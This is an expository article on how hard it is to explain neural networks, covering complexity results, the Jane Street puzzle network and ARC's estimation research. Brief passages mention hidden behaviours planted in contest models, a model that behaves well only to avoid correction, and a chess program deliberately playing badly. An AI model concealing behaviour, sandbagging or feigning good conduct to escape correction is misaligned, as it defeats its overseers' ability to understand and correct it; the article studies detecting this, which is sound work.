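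The irregularity disappears when one averages over all applicants to explain the model as a whole. In the same example, the average chance that two applicants who match on the known inputs get the same decision is 5/8 with no inputs known, 3/4 with debts known, and 1 with both known. Because this average never falls as inputs are added, dropping inputs one at a time finds a subset-minimal explanation. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, and that a fast method can also come within a constant factor of the smallest explanation. For single decisions, they prove that no fast method can guarantee a bounded approximation unless P = NP.

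Explanations are easier to find when the probabilities are measured on a fixed dataset, because the search over all possible inputs becomes a count over rows. But the results can differ from those for all possible inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from images represented as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks are enough to determine all the tree's decisions, but on all 4.3 billion possible images, 15 are needed. Removing the other five blocks based on the test images would therefore change some decisions, and the paper gives two inputs that differ in only one of those blocks and get different labels.

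Simas also proves that if every combination of inputs can occur, the smallest set of inputs that fixes all of a model's decisions is unique and consists of the inputs that can ever change a decision. One can therefore test each input separately instead of comparing sets, which helps explain why reasons for a whole model can be easier to find than reasons for one decision. Each test is still coNP-complete when the model is given as a compact circuit.

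Some combinations of inputs are not sensible, though. Suppose a decision tree tells images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels might guarantee "0" for every real digit but fail when the remaining pixels form part of a cat. Most readers want an explanation that ignores such absurd cases. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study the usual remedy, which is to add a second model that recognises realistic images and to ignore all others. Finding a subset-minimal reason for the tree alone takes polynomial time, but it becomes NP-hard when the second model is a neural network, because explaining the pair is at least as hard as explaining the harder of the two.

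### Circuits

Sufficient reasons refer only to inputs, whereas a mechanistic explanation has to identify parts of the network. The equivalent problem is to find a small circuit that reproduces the output by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, find that this is similarly hard. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but there are a huge number of possible circuits, and finding the smallest is NP-hard. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, checking it becomes hard too, and some of these problems are Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-hard. Many are also inapproximable.

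A weaker problem, finding a faithful circuit with at least one indispensable unit, is easy. If the network's units are removed one by one from the end of a fixed order, the output must stop matching at some point, because the full network reproduces its own output and the empty one does not. Binary search locates a unit whose removal breaks the match in about 20 tests for a million units. That unit and those before it in the order form the circuit, which may be nearly as large as the network.

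A circuit can match a network's output and contain no superfluous parts without settling which explanation a reader should get. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example. Six units feed an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One unit copies the input x2, two copy x1, two are 1 when x1 and x2 differ, and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x2. The easy method may return five of the six units, although the smallest circuit is the single unit that copies x2. A two-unit circuit, made of a copy of x1 and one of the units that compare x1 and x2, also gives the right output and needs both units. The one-unit circuit suggests that the network passes x2 along, while the two-unit circuit suggests that it compares the inputs and then undoes the comparison.

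### After the exponential time hypothesis

Until October 2026, many theorists assumed the *exponential time hypothesis*, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. This still allows methods faster than brute force. *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory* cites one that takes about 1.324<sup>n</sup> steps, which for 60 variables is some 20 million, compared with 10<sup>18</sup> for brute force.

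OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on October 26, 2026, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The new methods run in less than exponential but more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open, as the Czech news site Root.cz noted. OpenAI's method also counts solutions.

The results described so far don't depend on the refuted hypothesis. NP-hardness and the inapproximability results need P ≠ NP, and the claim that Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> problems are harder still needs a similar unproved assumption about that class. But we can no longer conclude that a hard problem takes exponential time. NP-hardness alone is compatible with a running time of 2<sup>√n</sup>, which is about 215 steps for n = 60. The 36,000 years above is the time one method takes, not a proven minimum.

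Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only beyond 10<sup>10000</sup> variables, so its advantage is theoretical for now. A formula that describes a network needs variables for the units as well as the inputs, so a gain measured in variables may not help someone explain a large network with few inputs.

The position is less clear in *parameterized complexity*, which studies how computing time depends on a second quantity besides the number of inputs n, such as the size k of the explanation. With 1,000 inputs, checking all 166 million sets of three at a million a second takes under three minutes, but checking all 8.3 trillion sets of five takes 95 days. With a *fixed-parameter* method, the power of n in the running time would not grow with k, though the running time could still rise steeply with k. Theorists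 conjecture that no such method exists for problems that are hard for a class called W[1]. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many circuit questions are W[1]-hard even when features such as the network's depth are small. Paper Notes' summary of *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes a similar result for proving properties of two-layer networks with few inputs.

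The exponential time hypothesis implies the W[1] conjecture and was one of the main reasons to believe it. The conjecture doesn't imply the hypothesis, so it could still be true now that the hypothesis has been refuted, but there is less evidence for it. Proving the conjecture may take a long time, since *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* (2018) gives evidence that this would be considerably harder than proving P ≠ NP. The W[1] results therefore deserve less confidence than the NP results. So does a theorem by Barceló and colleagues, which rests on a related conjecture and implies that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 36.

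### The Jane Street network

In February 2025, the trading firm Jane Street published a network and all its weights as a puzzle. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) gives its size as 2,721 layers of weights, with 55 inputs and one output. The network took a short text and returned 0 for almost any text one tried, including the puzzle's example, "vegetable dog". The only instructions were to work out what the network did, perhaps starting with the last two layers.

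Jane Street later described how one solver, a university student named Alex, went about it. His roommate had given up after two nights. Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody had built the network by hand. The last two layers were readable. They compared a 16-byte number v, computed by the rest of the network, with a stored number x. For each byte they calculated

max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1)

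which is 1 if the bytes are equal and 0 otherwise. The output was 1 only if all 16 bytes matched. What remained was to find out how the network computed v.

Alex spent hours tracing connections, looking for recognisable parts, and found none that helped. He then rewrote the network as a system of equations and inequalities and gave it to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all of them, but it didn't finish. Most units only copied a value from one layer to the next, so he merged them. This cut the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He then worked out the range of values each unit could take, which let him restate the problem as a logic formula with 200,000 variables. After a day, a SAT solver had reduced it to 20,000 variables but could get no further.

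He then reasoned that the puzzle's maker must have made it solvable. Since search had failed, this suggested a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The best-known functions of this kind are *hash functions*, which turn any text into a number of fixed length. The widths of the layers repeated in 32 identical cycles, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions work in 32 blocks. He ran some texts through the network and compared the numbers that reached the last two layers with several standard hashes of the same texts. The MD5 hashes matched.

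The network's result differed from MD5 for texts longer than 32 characters. But Alex now had an algorithm to compare the network with, so he could match its neurons to the variables in an MD5 program, which he had not managed by tracing alone. In two days he found the fault in the first seven layers, which stored the length of long texts incorrectly. Jane Street told him that the fault was accidental. The intended solution was to guess the text, which was two English words separated by a space. He had already tried this with the 10,000 most common words, and a longer list gave the answer.

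The network can be completely explained in one sentence to a reader who can look up MD5: it outputs 1 if the MD5 hash of the text equals the stored number and 0 otherwise, except that it gets the hash wrong for texts over 32 characters. This explanation came from a guess about the designer, confirmed by tests on examples, after days of work with complete access to the weights and two kinds of solver had failed to produce it. The tests could easily have missed the error on longer texts.

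Some simple questions remain unanswered even when the sentence is known. One is whether the first letter of "vegetable dog" is a sufficient reason for the output 0. Texts that start with "v" vastly outnumber the possible hash values, so at least one of them almost certainly gives 1. But nobody knows a practical way to find such a text, and without one nobody can show that the reason fails.

### Worst cases and trained networks

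Critics of these theorems would expect an example like the Jane Street network, because someone built it to be difficult, just as the proofs build difficult networks out of logic formulas. Training probably favours simpler functions, as experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest, and NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. Hadad and colleagues rely on this when they use a solver for an NP-complete problem in one step of their method. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as one limitation of their work.

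One reply is that finding an explanation remains hard under many restrictions meant to exclude the odd cases, including a limit to few layers and, if the W[1] conjecture holds, several other limits on circuits. Restricting a network's shape in these ways therefore doesn't make it easy to explain. But none of the theorems addresses whether the weights found by training are among the hard cases. Theorists who hope to find explanations while the network trains are betting that these weights are not.

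Another reply is that a network's developers can deliberately conceal a behaviour in it. In a 2026 Jane Street contest, nobody fully identified the behaviours hidden in two of three models, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Anyone examining networks from an untrusted source therefore can't assume the networks are typical.

I would put more weight on the measured performance of methods on trained networks, where the evidence is mixed.

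### What methods with guarantees can do

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four trained image classifiers. The classifiers came from the standard benchmarks for *verifiers*, which are programs that prove a statement about a network's output for a whole region of inputs. They joined each network to a copy containing only the proposed circuit, fed both the same input, and used a verifier to prove that the outputs stay close throughout a small neighbourhood of given images. They removed one component at a time for as long as the proof succeeded.

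For comparison, they ran the same search but tested each circuit only on sample images, as most existing methods do. That took less than a third of a second on average, but when they checked these circuits over the whole neighbourhood, between 10% and 47% held up, depending on the classifier. The circuits found with the verifier all held up and were only slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits. But finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes.

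An ordinary circuit search on a trained network often returns a circuit that doesn't match the network on nearby inputs, even though a faithful circuit of similar size often exists. This is better evidence that faithful explanations exist than that finding them takes little computation. The largest circuits in these experiments averaged about 66 components, and Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

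The alternative is to restrict the network. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies *neural additive models*, which add up the outputs of several small networks. If each small network receives a single input, the number of verifier runs needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But these models can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only for people without a job. Refaeli and colleagues prove that once each small network may receive even a fixed number of inputs together, the problem is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-hard again, as for networks in general. They conclude that exponential growth in computation is unavoidable in the worst case, which is a little too strong, since the usual assumptions rule out only polynomial growth.

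They found two ways around this. One is to test each small network at its own worst value for any input it shares with others. This is too pessimistic, because an input has only one value at a time. Any reason that passes the test is still sufficient, though perhaps not the shortest. The other is to build the model so that its inputs fall into small separate groups and interact only within a group. Finding the smallest reason is then feasible.

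The grouped models were tested on nine tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit, health and housing. Each explanation had to hold within a small distance of the case it explained. Average times ranged from 40 seconds to 14 minutes per explanation. On a set of home-loan applications, the average explanation used 21% of the inputs and took 12 minutes to find, while dropping inputs one at a time took 50 minutes and gave explanations that used 55% of the inputs.

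On data about bicycle hire, the method solved every case with groups of up to four or five inputs, but had much more trouble with groups of six. The model with groups of six was also the most accurate, at 93.0% compared with 91.6% for groups of four.

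## Whether explaining a network can be as cheap as training it

The hardness results in the last section apply to someone who has to explain a finished network from scratch. The developers who trained it have an advantage, because they have already used a great deal of computation to find the weights and can watch how the weights change during training. ARC's conjecture that finding an explanation takes roughly as much computation as training relies on this advantage. The conjecture covers explanations meant for an algorithm to use, not for people to read.

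### Explanation as a search

Paul Christiano made the original argument for ARC in 2022. He assumed that researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores how well a proposed explanation accounts for a behaviour. Finding an explanation is then the same sort of problem as training, except that the search is for numbers with a high score instead of weights with a low error.

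Suppose also that an explanation never needs more numbers than the network has weights. If developers found the network by trying every possible setting of its weights, they could find the explanation in no more time by trying every possible explanation. For a toy network with 20 one-bit weights, each search has about a million candidates. Real training instead improves the weights in small steps. For the argument to apply there, it must be possible after each step to repair a good explanation of the previous network with a change no larger than the change in the weights. Christiano argued that this holds for a simple search that tries random small changes, and thought it very plausible that the argument extends to *gradient descent*, the usual training method.

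If even this search is out of reach, a general method for finding readable explanations probably is too.

### The glider problem

The assumption that explanations are no larger than what they explain is false. Christiano himself gave a counterexample using the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Christiano estimates that these rules can be written in about 200 bits.

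Suppose someone fills a large grid at random, runs the simulation, and finds that two small patterns appear together far more often than expected by chance. The cause may be *gliders*, groups of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid. A glider fits in a 3-by-3 square, so its description is short. But another correlation might be caused by a pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to specify, and there is no upper limit on the size of such patterns. A search restricted to explanations as small as the rules would miss the larger pattern.

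Christiano's repair relies on the amount of computing the simulation takes. A pattern can produce a large correlation only if it turns up often, so anyone who uses as much computing to search random grids as the simulation uses will come across it. In a random grid, for example, about one 5-by-5 window in two million contains a glider with only dead cells around it, so someone who examines ten million windows should find about five.

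The conjecture then becomes that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the network and running it. The repair shows only that a search would encounter the right pattern; the scoring program must still detect that the pattern matters. In 2022 Christiano had neither a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

### The no-coincidence principle

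The conjecture also requires that an explanation exist. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, defends this by pointing to mathematics and physics. A simulation of billiard balls may show them gathering on one side of the table when a first calculation predicts an even spread, or a search algorithm may solve 99% of its problems when the calculation predicts 1%. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the computation well enough to calculate a result that approximately matches the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this belief the *no-coincidence principle*.

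The calculation doesn't have to be a proof. For example, mathematicians generally find the following argument a convincing reason to expect infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If each number's chance of being prime were independent of its neighbours', about one number in 190 would begin a twin pair. This proportion falls for larger numbers, but so slowly that the expected total of pairs grows without limit. The chances are not really independent, and correcting for this changes the figure but not the conclusion.

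### Matching random sampling

The 2022 argument depended on a formal definition that nobody had. In 2025 ARC settled on a test instead. An explanation passes if it lets an algorithm predict a network's average output as well as random sampling does. The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that suitable explanations always exist.

Write M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x) for the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a *context*, which fixes the question that someone is asking about the network. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of its weights an explanation, that meet four conditions:

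- The length of π is at most proportional to the number of weights.
- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs of the network.
- On average over random contexts, the squared error of G is at most ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the output:

E<sub>c</sub>[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)])<sup>2</sup>] ≤ ε<sup>2</sup> E<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)]]

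- G is *mechanistic*, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The limits on time and error are the same as for ordinary sampling. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 1 on 49% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the estimate is typically off by half a percentage point.

Without the context c, π could be the network's average output, and G could copy it. In the lending network, c might be an applicant's debt and x the income. The explanation must be written before anyone picks the debt, and must then support a good estimate of the approval rate for that debt. If c has 100 bits, it has too many possible values for the explanation to list an answer for each.

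ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling, because some of what a network does has no structure to exploit. In the first section's circuit with 100 inputs, the outputs for the 1,024 combinations that matter are effectively random. With time for 512 runs, an estimator that knows which inputs matter can check 512 combinations and assume that half of the rest give 1. Its squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, a modest improvement. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

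### What "mechanistic" means

The circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) has three inputs, each independently 1 half the time. A simple mechanistic method estimates how often the output is 1 by multiplying probabilities at each AND. Each inner AND is 1 with probability 1/4, so the estimate is 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. Explaining that both inner ANDs share x2 is enough to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

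In ARC's main example, the explanation gives a reason to expect an average output of 0 and nothing more. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs of n bits each and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/2<sup>n</sup>, about 0.0000001 for n = 30, because it has established the output for only those 100 inputs and the explanation gives no structural reason to expect the same output on the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, and the estimator can give 1 only once it has that explanation.

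ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only a rough test of whether the algorithm avoids random sampling. The matching sampling principle is therefore not yet stated with enough mathematical precision to be strictly proved or refuted.

### Explaining while training

For the "train and explain" version of the principle, ARC treats training as an algorithm T that turns a string of random bits into weights. ARC conjectures that every T has a companion algorithm E, which turns the same random bits into an explanation and whose running time is at most proportional to T's. E follows the training run and extends the explanation as training adds structure to the weights. The error bound then has to hold on average over random bits as well as contexts. If E takes exactly as long as T, the developers pay twice the cost of training in total, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a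 catastrophe.

ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. Suppose a training procedure tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can record this because it followed the search, but the weights contain no short evidence for it. Checking explanations would multiply the estimator's permitted time by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. Trust in an explanation would have to rest on the training run that produced it, which is little help to someone who receives a network from an untrusted source.

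Christiano's replies to readers of his 2026 post show how little a person might learn from such an explanation. Given an explanation of a chess program, an algorithm should be able to predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computing than it takes to play the games out. But nobody could use the explanation to teach a person the rules of chess. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the developers would see a lower estimate of its chance of winning there, but no statement that it "is not trying". So if ARC succeeded completely, it would show that explanation is possible in general, but not that readable explanation is possible in general.

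### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's clearest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Each layer has n units, the weights are random, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The task is to estimate one such network's average output from its weights.

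For a single unit, a formula can replace running the network. If z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of max(0, z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random draws would typically be off by 0.006. The summed input to each first-layer unit is exactly normal, so a similar formula gives its exact average activation. In later layers the summed inputs are only approximately normal, and the units are correlated.

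Wu and colleagues handle this with *cumulants*, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. Starting with the input's cumulants, the algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, using polynomials to approximate the rule that each unit applies to its sum. Tracking more orders of cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

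To reach a squared error of about ε<sup>2</sup>, sampling takes time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>, which is less by a factor of n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation rules and a target squared error no larger than about 1/n<sup>2</sup>. It doesn't establish how wide a network must be before the algorithm is faster, so they also ran experiments. On networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 units and the usual max(0, z) rule, their algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same error. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that they often took longer to run, because nobody had tuned the code for the hardware.

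The advantage was largest for rare events. Using as much arithmetic as sampling N random inputs, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For N = 10,000, such an event happens once in a million inputs, so sampling would almost certainly miss it.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, however, and the estimator needs no explanation. The result is good evidence that an algorithm can deal efficiently with the unstructured part of a network's behaviour, but not that one can find the structure that training adds. ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the inductive step is to update the explanation after each step of training. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the explanation would have to identify them. ARC has made partial progress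 on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the last set of weights is trained. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks, including the tiny ones it has released as tests.

### The estimation contest

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd held a public contest on the problem of random networks. Entrants submitted algorithms that took the weights of a random MLP and estimated its average outputs within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Any method was allowed, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

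Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge had $50,000 in prizes and used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entrant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* and found that the best purely structural one had 7.94 times the squared error of a refined sampling scheme on the same networks. That scheme replaces random inputs with 66,048 directions spread very evenly over a sphere.

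Another team tested how far structural methods could go by giving one the true averages and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could know. The method would have placed about fifth. That ranking probably understates it slightly, because the leaderboard still included a top entry that the organisers later removed.

The leading samplers did use the weights, for instance to skip units that almost never fire. Liston's *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* describes an entry that combined sampling with structural estimation. A structural estimate carried through all 32 layers accumulated too much error, so the entry ran between 6,000 and 8,600 inputs through the network and averaged the outputs. It also made a structural estimate of the average activations at layer 22 and compared it with the sample's averages there to measure how unrepresentative the sample was. It then carried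 the difference forward to the last layer and subtracted 60% of it from the result.

Depth was a large part of the problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if their method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with L layers of width n, its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)<sup>K</sup>. L/n was 1/64 in their main experiments but 1/8 in Phase 1. jamesrahenry measured the depth at which sampling overtakes the structural approach as about 24 layers for a width of 64 and more than 48 for a width of 1,024. The two methods were almost level at the size used in Phase 1, so the refinements to sampling probably decided the outcome.

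For Phase 2, which closed to submissions on October 17, 2026, AIcrowd switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive. This brought the depth-to-width ratio L/n back to 1/64. ARC and AIcrowd could choose the network size for their contest, but the matching sampling principle covers every architecture. Matching even plain sampling is still an open problem for random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width, so ARC's base case is incomplete.

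### Objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. In 2025 he put the chance that the full programme would work at about zero, while his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

Matolcsi doubts that every surprising fact has a short explanation, and his example is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC must therefore hold that the conjecture is false or that everyone has overlooked a simple reason for it.

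A further difficulty with trained networks worried Matolcsi more. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training text, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to accept some facts like this as given. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it cannot reveal a model that behaves well only to avoid correction. He saw no principled way to decide which facts to accept.

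The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. But a search rewarded for such connections could use up its computation on physics the network never learned. The computation needed to find the explanation would then no longer be tied to the computation used in training. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no plan for directing the search to the parts that matter.

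Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's approach had changed. When a computation defines a network's whole task, as in chess, ARC now aims to explain everything without taking any fact as given. In 2025 it might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a fact the network had learned. Now it wants to calculate from the rules and the weights how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning. ARC also no longer has a budget to divide among topics. One explanation, about as large as the network, should support answers to typical questions about it, and the estimator handles unstructured detail by running longer. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question.

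For networks trained on data from the world, Christiano proposes to learn simple facts about the data and derive the network's behaviour from them. A network needs very few weights to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that prefers simple facts would not adopt it as a starting point. This is a reasonable way to draw the line, but ARC has not tested it and doesn't plan to until it can explain networks with purely computational tasks. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make those first steps more ambitious.

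Matolcsi also pointed out that developers may stop training networks from scratch. If a company keeps adapting an old base model, ARC's algorithm will have missed the training that produced most of the model's structure. He thought ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model.

Another critic called ARC's programme a bet on P = NP, and Christiano answered that the two aren't really related. The error bound supports his answer. Suppose a 3-SAT formula with 60 variables and exactly one solution is written as a network that outputs 1 only for that solution. The average output is 2<sup>−60</sup>, and the variance is almost the same. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of 2<sup>−120</sup>, which is within the bound as long as ε<sup>2</sup> is at least 2<sup>−60</sup>. For any smaller ε, the estimator has time for more than 2<sup>60</sup> runs, enough to try every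 input. The matching sampling principle therefore never requires a fast way to solve the formula. Because the principle concerns averages, it avoids the worst cases of the last section, which involve guarantees for every input, but it also doesn't provide such guarantees.

### Two bets and their odds

Christiano now describes the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely. On this view, a network with trillions of weights is more complex than anything mathematicians have explained, but not fundamentally different.

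The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Christiano's evidence is again the history of mathematics, where people found thousands of phenomena and reliably explained them, all by hand. If the two tasks are as close in difficulty for gradient descent, it should be able to find explanations for whatever it finds in training. He thinks the chance of this is less than 50%. The history is weak evidence because people did both the finding and the explaining, and they tend to look where they expect to understand something. Gradient descent instead keeps whatever lowers the error, whether or not anyone could explain it.

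Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to extend the method to networks trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

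## Whether an explanation is true of the network

An explanation may be short and easy to find but still false of the network. Researchers check explanations mostly by intervention, and they also test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the network's outputs. A false explanation can pass any of these tests, and a true one can fail some of them.

### Convincing and true

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against mistaking a plausible explanation, which convinces people, for a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its decision. A program trained on explanations that people wrote will produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training ties them to the model whose decisions they describe. The paper gives the example of a judge who reads a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation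 is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the forecast.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Anyone who could tell by looking whether it matched the model would already understand the model. Comparing it with an expert's reasons has the same problem, because when a model gets a wrong answer for a bad reason, an accurate explanation has to give that bad reason. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are interpretable by design, and treat their readability as a claim to test. Many researchers once treated attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

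Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that all-or-nothing verdicts are unproductive. They reason that an explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. This isn't true of every network, since the lending network has an exact one-sentence explanation. But it is probably true of large networks, and for those it makes sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs.

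### Changing the inputs

Suppose a program labels a film review positive if it contains "superb" or "delightful", and a review contains both. Someone explains the label by highlighting "superb". The usual test is *erasure*. If we delete "superb", the label stays positive, so the word wasn't necessary. If we delete everything else, the label also stays positive, so the word was sufficient. The explanation therefore fails the first measure, *comprehensiveness*, and passes the second, *sufficiency*. A highlight can't show that either word would be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is false of this program.

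Erasing words also produces texts unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange, even if the missing word had little to do with the original decision. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, also cites work showing that a developer can game both measures, raising the scores without changing the model's predictions or its explanations.

Other tests compare two models. Some researchers call an explanation method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. This assumes that models that make the same decisions reach them in the same way, but the lending network and its look-alike rule do not.

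Changing a network's inputs can show whether its output depends on them in the way an explanation predicts, but only for the changes tried. A single counterexample can refute the explanation. This method reveals little about the steps inside the network.

### What a score for each input can tell you

*Feature attribution* gives every input a number for its contribution to the output. ("Feature" in this literature just means an input.) Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

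- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a *baseline*, a reference set of inputs such as the training data or an all-black image.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both. SHAP averages how much the output changes when an input is added to different subsets of the other inputs, with baseline values replacing the missing ones. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to an input along the straight line from the baseline to the case being explained.

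People use these scores to answer questions like "Would a higher income help this applicant?" or "Does the diagnosis depend on the watermark on the X-ray?" Both are about how the output behaves when one input moves a short distance δ from its current value. The theorem requires the baseline to include some values of the input outside that distance. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine that local behaviour with a simple function made of straight pieces everywhere else, as ordinary neural networks are.

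The theorem limits how well the score can distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. The worst-case chance of a correct verdict over all rising models and the worst-case chance over all falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip achieves without using the model.

Three tiny networks with a single input z show why. The baseline is z = 0 and the case to explain is z = 1.

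| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of z | If z rises a little above 1, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 1 | +1 | rises |
| 3z − 4 max(0, z − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | +1 | falls |
| z + 4 max(0, 0.5 − z) | 2 | 1 | −1 | rises |

With one input, completeness alone makes the score equal to the difference between the two outputs. Integrated Gradients gives the second network a score of +1 because the slope is 3 over half of the path and −1 over the other half, which averages to 1. The first network has the same score as the second but the opposite behaviour at z = 1, and it has the opposite score to the third but behaves identically above z = 0.5. Linearity extends the example to networks with many inputs, because a network may ignore all but one of them.

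The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For example, in the models az<sup>2</sup> − z, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score at z = 1 is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1 if the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for a family of such models. Their statement of this result leaves out the condition that the baseline averages 0, but it needs some such condition, because with a baseline fixed at 0.8 the signs in the example differ only about 2% of the time.

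They then trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images, and checked the scores against how the output changed when they varied one input at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at the immediate neighbourhood of an input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. So ordinary training doesn't seem to rule out the networks that the theorem relies on.

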